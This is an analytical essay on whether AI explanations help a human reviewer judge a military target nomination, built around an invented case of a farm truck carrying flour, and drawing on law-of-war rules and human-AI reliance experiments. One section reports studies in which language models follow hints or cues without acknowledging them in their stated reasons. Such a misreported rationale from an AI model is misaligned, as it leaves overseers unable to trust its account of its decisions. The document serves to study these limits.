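A confidence score usually comes from a function that turns the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. If "farm truck" is not on the classifier's list, the full 100% for an image of one is divided among other types. Even when the correct type is on the list, another type can get a higher percentage if the training images cover the correct one poorly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types and varied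 the radar's downward viewing angle. When the training and test angles differed by 45 degrees, the network recognised the vehicles 22.4% of the time. Shaya then added training images from the test angle for all but a few types. Recognition of those few fell to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to types it had seen from that angle.

Testers check calibration by grouping past nominations by score and counting how many in each group were right. If 91 of 100 nominations with a score of 91% were army trucks, the score is calibrated, but only for the mix of traffic in the test. Suppose the reviewer's district has ten times as many farm trucks per army truck as the test did. If each farm truck is still as likely to receive that score, these nominations will include 90 farm trucks for every 91 army trucks, so only about half will be right, although the screen still shows 91%.

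A language model writes a rationale one word at a time, each a likely continuation of the data, the instructions and the text so far. It may write its reasons before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, or afterwards. If the classifier is a separate program, the language model can justify the 91% only from the classifier's inputs and result, because it has no access to the calculation that produced the figure.

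### What the law requires her to decide

The main written rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty on international armed conflicts. Not every military power has joined it, but the ICRC regards its central rules on attacks as customary law as well. For the truck they amount to five questions:

1. **Is it a military objective now?** Under Article 52, its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".
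2. **What else could it be?** If an object normally serves civilian purposes and there is doubt about its use, Article 52 requires a presumption that it is not in military use. Article 50 likewise requires her to treat the driver as a civilian if she doubts his status.
3. **Who is nearby?** Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm.
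4. **Would the expected civilian harm be excessive?** This is the test in the rule of proportionality.
5. **What more could anyone feasibly check?** Those who plan or decide on the attack must do "everything feasible to verify" the target.

Other staff may answer the fourth question, but someone has to answer it before the attack. If destroying any of several objectives would bring a similar advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least. A reviewer cannot make that comparison from a display about a single truck.

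### Comparing the displays with the questions

The table applies these questions to the invented nomination. The last row is the dated list of inputs.

| Display | Military objective now? | What else could it be? | Who is nearby? | Excessive harm? | What more to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Likely type of vehicle only | No | No | No | No |
| Heat map | Only where the visual evidence lies | A hint, if the colours lie off the truck | No | No | A part of the picture to look at again |
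| List of factors | Partly, through the stop and the nearby vehicles | No | No | No | Yes, facts to compare with other sources |
| Similar past cases | By resemblance only | Yes, if the archive includes civilian trucks | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual | Partly, by showing how much depends on the stop | No | No | No | Yes, the stop |
| Written rationale | Partly, from the data the system has | Only if designers ask for alternatives | Only if the system has searched for people | No | Sometimes |
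| Dated list of inputs | Partly, through the age of the evidence | No | No | No | Yes, old or unused sources |

The "no" entries have a common cause. Afroogh and colleagues write that explanations in this field generally concern how a model works rather than how the world works. In the Shapley formula, N contains only the factors the software received, so missing data such as the cooperative's flour deliveries cannot be assigned any share of the score.

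Old information is almost as hard to notice. The stop from an hour ago contributes 26 points even if analysts withdrew the report ten minutes ago and nobody updated the database. The reviewer could also miss civilians. A family walking beside the road has little effect on the truck's score, so a faithful heat map leaves them dark, and the reviewer could mistake the dark area for an empty one.

Designers could fill several of the gaps by adding a detector for people, the time of each report, and the second- and third-ranked types. These additions would probably help her more than a better heat map. They would describe the scene and the evidence but not explain the 91%. The fourth question would also remain, because the military advantage depends on the commander's plans and a count of bystanders can't establish how much harm is excessive.

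A fair test of the display is whether it helps the reviewer with any of her questions, since few supporters would expect it to answer all of them and she also has live video. The list of factors and the counterfactual do help, mainly by guiding her to other evidence. They direct her to the stop at the store, the fact most worth checking.

### Explanations and the legality of a weapon

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made a broader legal case for explanations. She accepted that they would not make a weapon better at telling civilians from fighters, but argued that they would show the limits of its ability to do so. In simulated trials, operators could see which cues the weapon responded to and how it handled unfamiliar ones. Lawyers could then debate whether it was accurate enough for a particular use, instead of whether anyone could predict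 its behavior. Commanders could check that it used the proportionality factors they had programmed. If something went wrong, responsibility could fall on whoever had studied the explanations and assigned the weapon its task.

This argument is strongest before deployment, when Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

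Salmanowitz also suggested programming a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. That is riskier, because the safeguard would test the explanation, not the process that selected the target. A weapon that selected the truck because of its tarpaulin but produced an acceptable explanation about its route would pass. She made her whole argument conditional on the success of explainable AI research, which must include producing explanations that faithfully reflect how the system made its decision.

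### Whether heat maps are faithful

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, defines a faithful heat map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output and no others. A reviewer cannot tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it.

Adebayo and colleagues had demonstrated the problem in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains it should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, another common method, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training. When the researchers trained networks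 on images with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A reviewer could therefore see a neat outline of the truck whatever the classifier had learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of random noise easily passes the randomisation test, because two such maps have nothing in common. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves intact much of what the network responds to, so even a faithful map should not change completely. When they instead blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured how the network's output changed, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than several gradient methods that had beaten it in the randomisation test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats randomisation tests as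 necessary but not sufficient.

Some widely used maps still do badly on randomisation tests. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of software that detects crop disease, includes such a test on 40 images of apple plants. A correlation near zero between a method's maps before and after randomisation means that the method depends on what the network learned. Randomising only the final layer gave a correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's maps changed greatly only after the randomisation reached earlier layers, so they depended heavily on the basic structure of the picture.

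Tests that cover or blur parts of an image have weaknesses too. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results depend on the size of the patches, what replaces them and whether the tester tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. A grey square over the cargo bed, for example, creates an image unlike any in the training set, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The study also cites evidence that changes too small for people to see can alter a heat map, so an enemy with access to the video feed might be able to manipulate the explanation. An army would have to test its chosen method on its own classifier, and again after retraining.

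### Whether language models report what drove their answers

Researchers often test a model's written reasons by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of the model's reasons would mention the hint.

Reasoning models often fail to acknowledge hints they were given. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a display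 that showed the reviewer only the final answer would omit many acknowledgments. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of judging the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Results with images are closer to the truck's case. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) used 50 pictures of coloured shapes on which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. When they added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer, the model chose that answer in 44 cases, and in 40 of these its explanation did not mention the marks. When they also added a misleading sentence, the model made more errors, 49 in all, but only six of the explanations mentioned neither cue. In a further comparison on 40 pictures, asking for evidence and acknowledgment reduced the number of errors with no mention of the cues from six to none, but the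 model still followed the misleading cues 39 times.

If an analyst has wrongly tagged the truck as "military" on an earlier image, a rationale that mentions the tag might reassure the reviewer that the software has taken the tag into account, when it has only followed it.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' answers before and after one object was removed from each of several thousand pictures. The models' reasoning sometimes omitted an object whose removal greatly shifted the answer, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal hardly changed it. Explanations that the models wrote after answering matched the shifts better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, which is encouraging for rationales written after a system has nominated a target.

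Other evidence favours written reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and an account that leaves out one influence may indeed report the others accurately. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models could edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The eight models in the object-removal tests had at most 38 billion parameters, so larger models might do better on those tests too. They may not, though, because Young found that a model's family and training method predicted acknowledgment better than its size did.

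*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests may not suit these explanations. A language model can give different answers and reasons when asked the same question twice, and asking for reasons may change the answer. If the tests are unsuitable, a low score does not prove that a rationale is false, and an army has no established way to show that it is true.

### Catching a model that relies on the background

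Supporters can accept most of these limits and still argue that an incomplete explanation can expose a gross error. Radar recognition provides an example. For more than 25 years, researchers have measured progress on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and networks now identify about 99% of the images correctly. According to Shaya, Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM maps to examine a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that for six of the ten types it relied on the ground around the vehicle.

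Other methods support that finding. Li and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and calculated a Shapley value for each. In one network that identified 98% of the test images correctly, the ground accounted for 50% of the total and the vehicle for only 27%. Shaya removed the vehicle, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

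This reliance on the ground lowers accuracy when the ground changes. On a newer set of images, Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the scenes where it had trained and 22.8% in new ones. A version shown only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes. An army that looked only at the 96.8% figure might have deployed the software in any district. Its engineers could have noticed the reliance on the ground from a few dozen heat maps, even if each map was only roughly faithful.

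Colours over the road would also warn the reviewer, but they wouldn't prove that the truck is civilian, because a classifier can be right by luck. Colours in the expected place are much weaker evidence, because the flour truck also has a covered cargo bed and its heat map could look exactly like an army transport's.

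## Whether explanations help people catch the machine's errors

A heat map or a list of factors may direct reviewers to the evidence most worth checking, but only a trial with people can show whether they then reject more of the wrong nominations. The trial must measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice, because overall accuracy can rise even as people accept more of the wrong advice.

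Suppose the truck classifier makes 100 nominations and 90 are right. One group of reviewers sees only the nominations, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right nominations accepted | 92% | 98% |
| Share of wrong nominations accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Right nominations accepted, out of 90 | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| Wrong nominations accepted, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
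| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 86.8 | 90.2 |

A decision is correct if the reviewer accepts a right nomination or rejects a wrong one. With explanations, correct decisions rise from 86.8 to 90.2 out of 100, so the army could truthfully report that the display had improved accuracy. But someone who accepted every nomination without looking would score 90, and reviewers with explanations accept eight wrong nominations instead of six. The whole gain comes from rejecting fewer of the 90 right nominations.

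With explanations, reviewers wrongly reject 5.4 fewer targets but wrongly accept two more. The display does harm overall if attacking a flour truck is more than 2.7 times as bad as letting an army transport go. The attack cannot be undone, while an army can often find the transport again later.

The result also depends on how often the software is right. In a district full of farm trucks, perhaps only 50 of the 100 nominations would be right. If reviewers still accepted the same shares of right and wrong nominations, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from 66 to 59. Experimenters often choose cases on which their software makes many errors, so their overall accuracy figures may not apply to a system that makes few.

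### People accept more advice, right or wrong

Early experiments often found that people made better decisions when software explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the software in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, who could improve just by agreeing with it more. They therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed the task in each condition. Some judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with software that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions like those in the American law school admission test (LSAT), with software that was right 65% of the time.

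Everyone who had the software's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, and for the logic questions they were short arguments that a researcher had adapted from a textbook or written to match.

The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, people scored 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. But for beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the software was right and lowered it when the software was wrong. People had a financial reason to look for errors in the review tasks, where they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the software.

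The book reviews were an exception, where highlighting the words behind the recommendation improved performance by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the software's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less after seeing a few.

Language models now write explanations that are much more fluent than these highlights, but the explanations have not clearly changed the pattern. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory, but the tasks were civilian. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

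Accuracy did not change significantly as the text became more persuasive, although the researchers had expected it to fall. People followed the model's prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The increase did not require manipulative language. The extremely persuasive text raised reliance less than the neutral text did, and it made people slower to decide.

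Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles. The students answered alone, then saw the software's answer, and finally saw a heat map or a written explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the software's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the software's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. If the truck's reviewer reacts the same way, the heat map will make her surer of her decision but no more likely to be right.

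### When checking is easier than doing the task

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain by being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. For instance, an argument about a logic question can take about as long to read and assess as the question takes to answer.

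In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with simulated software that suggested an answer and could highlight a path as its explanation. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when given explanations, because following a marked path takes much less effort than searching for one. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to read, and when they earned more for a correct answer. These reductions occurred without any procedure that forced people to think first.

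Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are probably very slow to find but quick to check. A person with a marked path can check each step and needs to search the maze herself only if the path fails.

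Fok and Weld supported the account with a table of 29 earlier results, which they checked for cases where a person and software together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer in 24 of the results. The combination did better in only three of these, and in those three it also did better without the explanations. They judged that the explanation did allow verification in the other five results, and the combination did better in all five. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, which made it easier to find such a striking pattern.

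If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters much less to the reviewer than to an engineer. A marked path is useful even if the software found the exit another way. A list of factors that leads the reviewer to a withdrawn report helps her even if it misstates how much the report influenced the classifier. A perfectly faithful heat map does not help her if she cannot tell from the bright area what the truck is carrying. They limit their argument to individual decisions. By verification they mean checking a single answer, not the expert testing of whole systems that Afroogh and colleagues propose.

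An explanation may also let people verify only one of the possible answers. A valid path proves that the maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that it has none. Similarly, if the video showed soldiers unloading shells from the truck, the reviewer could confirm the nomination, but if the truck's cover were closed, the reviewer could neither confirm nor reject it.

### Factory inspectors and radiologists

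Most of these experiments used volunteers or students on tasks that were not part of their job. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested professionals. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. All of them saw a quality score from the software, and some also saw a heat map of the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score alone or with a heat map as well.

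Both groups were more accurate with heat maps. Senoner and colleagues averaged people's accuracy on normal images with their accuracy on images showing a defect or lesion, so that the many normal images would not dominate the result. This balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3% for the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% for the radiologists. The heat maps did not slow either group significantly. The workers took about five seconds per image and the radiologists about ten, so a display can sometimes help even in a quick review.

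Factory workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the software's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. Radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the wrong predictions, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. Their average accuracy still rose, because they followed 82.1% of the right predictions, compared with 72.4% without heat maps. The radiologists' results show the same pattern as the invented example, in a task that radiologists perform at work.

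That part of the evidence is limited, however. The published accuracy rates imply that the software misjudged only five of the 50 X-rays and five of the 200 circuit boards. Senoner and colleagues report a significance test for the factory workers' improvement in overruling errors but none for the radiologists' decline, so the decline may be due to chance.

If the difference is real, the verification account plausibly explains it. The factory workers could compare the spot marked by the heat map with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist can also look at the marked part of an X-ray, but a faint shadow there may or may not be a lesion, and the heat map does not show which. The truck's heat map is more like the radiologist's, because the reviewer can look at the cargo bed but cannot see what is under the cover.

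Professional experience does not explain the difference, since the factory workers averaged 13.8 years and the radiologists 13.5. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online. Heat maps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for factory workers. Experts probably gain more than novices from a marked spot, but it helps either group only if it shows something they can recognise.

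### When a wrong explanation looks wrong

An explanation can expose an error if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. For example, the reader can see that a false path through a maze runs into a wall. But words highlighted in a beer review to explain a recommendation come from the review whether or not the recommendation is right, so they seldom give the reader a reason to object.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high school graduates to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they mostly could not check the answer. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and there were 25 people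 in each condition.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning and one-sided arguments did not help people catch errors, but they did not clearly make them worse at it. People accepted many more right answers with these explanations, while their acceptance of wrong ones rose by only about four points with a one-sided argument and did not rise at all with the full reasoning. The paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct, is stronger than these figures support. People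 accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, but each condition included only about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so even that seven-point difference could easily be chance.

When participants rated the model's full reasoning helpful for understanding its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. Most of the answers in that second group were wrong, so confusing or poor reasoning seems to have served as a warning. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of cases, and they also accepted the most wrong answers when shown it. Designers who make a clumsy explanation read more smoothly may therefore remove a useful warning.

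Other evidence suggests that people benefit more from material they can check than from a better argument. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues on general knowledge questions. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong ones when they also saw sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

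The most favourable result for written explanations comes from the logic questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers corrected 27.5% of the errors and accepted 62.5% of the right answers. Those who also saw the model's explanations corrected 47.5% of the errors, still less than half, and accepted 89.2% of the right answers.

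This is quite different from what Bansal and colleagues found with the same type of question. One group in the new experiment saw the explanations that Bansal's team had prepared, and corrected 36.2% of the errors. A logic question gives readers everything they need to test the argument, so a careful reader can notice that a step does not follow. ChatGPT-5 may also have written arguments whose gaps were easier to see. Cohen and colleagues did not test either possibility, and each group had only 20 students. They also report the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

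On visual puzzles, by contrast, students with written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the software's errors, while students who saw the probability of each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The differences among the groups were not statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones because the reader doesn't have to translate the words back into shapes. Someone reading a written rationale about a drone image would have to make that translation.

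### Who is better at the task, and who learns from mistakes

Reviews of many experiments support explanations less than their advocates had hoped. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with software did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Explaining the software's output made no significant difference.

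Who was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both people and software working alone when people were better than the software (g = 0.46), but did worse than the software alone when the software was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people scored 81% at recognising birds, the software 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the software 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust themselves. A reviewer who can recognise farm trucks from the air may therefore use the classifier's advice well, while one who cannot has little basis for disagreeing with it.

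A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002). However, the comparison was exploratory, and experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

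Higher accuracy with an explanation display than without AI help does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors. If the AI is usually right, people can improve by agreeing with it more often. Suppose reviewers working alone judge 80 of 100 trucks correctly, and the classifier judges 90 correctly. If a display persuaded the reviewers to accept all the classifier's judgments, they would judge ten more trucks correctly but miss all ten of its errors.

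Results may be poor partly because participants seldom find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review and finds that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

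People might use feedback to learn which kinds of explanation accompany errors. If the reviewer found out after every shift which trucks had belonged to farms, she might notice that a stop at the store often appears in the explanation when the classifier is wrong. But Berger and colleagues compared different experiments, none of which tested the effect of giving or withholding feedback. Feedback is also not always enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and reliance on wrong predictions still rose.

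Higher stakes may also help, since people in the maze experiments overrelied less when they earned more for being right. A reviewer who knows that a mistake could kill a farmer has a stronger reason to be careful than any of these participants had, but only experiments with soldiers could show whether she is more careful. Her motivation would not help much if neither the screen nor her other sources contained the information needed to tell whether the machine was right.

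### What to expect for the truck

The table compares the experiments that reported how many of the software's errors people missed. For the logic questions, a miss includes rejecting the software's answer but choosing another wrong one.

| Task | Could people check the answer from what they saw? | Errors missed without explanations | Errors missed with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | Yes, by comparing the marked spot with a faultless board | 13.6% | 3.1% |
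| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, with effort, by working through the text | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | Partly | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Exam problems, one-sided argument (Palod and colleagues) | Seldom | 54.2% | 58.0% |

With explanations, people missed fewer errors on the tasks where they could check the answer and slightly more on the others. This is weak evidence for the verification account because there were few studies and few errors. The maze experiments support it better because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how much effort checking took.

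The flour truck case resembles the exam problems because the reviewer cannot tell from the display whether the truck carries flour or ammunition. The evidence suggests that such a display would make her accept more correct nominations and feel more confident in her decisions. She would probably miss about as many wrong nominations as she would without it, or somewhat more.

The increase would probably be smaller than the 20 points in the invented example. Radiologists missed about seven percentage points more of the software's errors with heat maps. If the same happened in an army reviewing 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, its reviewers would accept about seven more wrong nominations. They might never find out about these mistakes if nobody could inspect the trucks afterwards, which would keep them from learning as people with feedback do.

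The prediction differs for parts of the display that lead to evidence outside it. If the list of factors includes the stop at the store, the reviewer can ask whether the report of that stop is still valid, and a quick reply might expose the error. If getting an answer takes five minutes and she has fifteen seconds, the maze experiments suggest that she will usually accept the nomination without asking.

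Designers could also show the case against the nomination, for example that farmers in this district use the same covered trucks and that the video shows no soldiers. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. Bansal and colleagues saw less overreliance in a pilot study when the software highlighted evidence for both answers, though this did not improve overall accuracy. This is the most promising change to the explanation itself when nobody can see a truck's cargo, but an army would need a larger trial before relying on it.

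## Whether the findings hold for soldiers and lethal decisions

Participants in those experiments solved mazes or inspected circuit boards, and none of them were deciding whether to kill someone. Soldiers train for such decisions and answer for them to superiors and sometimes to courts. This training and accountability could make them more careful with a machine's advice than civilians are, or quicker to take it. A few experiments used tasks closer to targeting, but most of them tested civilians, and only two clearly varied the explanation.

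### Knowing why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that tested explanations in a military task. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. At first they trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. This explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

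The researchers explained the aid's general weaknesses, not its reasons for judging a particular slide, so their explanation resembles a training course more than a heat map. This is a problem for governments and ministries that would rely on training to give operators an adequate understanding. If an instructor tells the truck's reviewer that the classifier confuses covered farm trucks with army transports, she may look harder at covered trucks. But she may also excuse the classifier's errors because she can now explain them, and stop treating them as a sign that it performs badly. The students' unwarranted trust suggests that the second reaction is a real risk.

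*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment in which 91 students viewed 226 slides of the same kind, either alone or with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. It examined misuse (relying on the aid too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common, at a rate of 0.27 against 0.13 for disuse, however reliable the aid was.

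People can accept an aid's wrong advice at a higher rate than they reject its right advice and still make fewer errors of the first kind, because the totals also depend on how often the aid is right. If they err on 27% of the slides where the aid is wrong and 13% of those where it is right, an aid that is right on 90 slides out of 100 leaves them with about three errors of the first kind and twelve of the second. With an aid that is right on only 60 slides, the numbers are about eleven and eight. An army with an accurate classifier could therefore find that its reviewers mostly err by rejecting good nominations and conclude that overreliance is not its problem, even though the few bad nominations they accept might be the ones that kill civilians.

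### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make participants feel the seriousness of a decision to kill. They showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and asked them to treat the simulation as seriously as possible. They also told participants that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could avoid harm by never firing.

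In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants at the start that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with the participant half the time.

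| | Students, with a robot in the room or projected on a wall (135 people) | American adults online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that departed from the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

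When the robot agreed, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement meant nothing.

The robot gave no reasons for its verdicts in any condition. Holbrook and colleagues varied how human it seemed, from a life-sized humanoid with facial expressions to a machine that showed its verdict in a text box. This made little difference. Online participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid and in 65.1% with the text box. Because a bare verdict was enough to reverse most of the disputed identifications, removing the explanation from a display would not by itself protect a reviewer from bad advice.

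The participants' deference to the robot was more reasonable than the figures make it look. They couldn't check their answers, because the photograph came back with no evidence of which symbol it had carried, and they never learned whether they had been right. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and it makes sense to defer to an adviser you believe is better when you can't check. They would also have struggled to notice that the advice was random. The robot disagreed with them in six rounds out of 12, only two more than they should have expected from a good adviser. Someone who is right in 70% of rounds and an adviser who is right in 90% would disagree in about a third of them, or four out of 12, if their mistakes are unrelated.

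Nobody could verify the answers in this task, in the sense used in the earlier experiments, just as nobody can verify a judgment about the cargo of a covered truck. But the reviewer can also look at live video and call her intelligence staff. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real procedures for detecting threats.

The gravity of killing did affect people's choices. In both experiments, participants were more reluctant to abandon an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". By the published coefficients, the odds that someone's decision about firing would depart from their first identification were more than twice as high if that identification was "enemy". This is somewhat reassuring about the flour truck, because a reviewer who already thinks it belongs to a farm would have to change her mind in the direction that participants resisted. But the nomination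 would normally reach her before she had formed a view of her own, and then she would not have this protection.

### Friend or foe: the public and West Point cadets

In the next two experiments, participants could usually check the answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They learned whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, but not why it made its suggestion.

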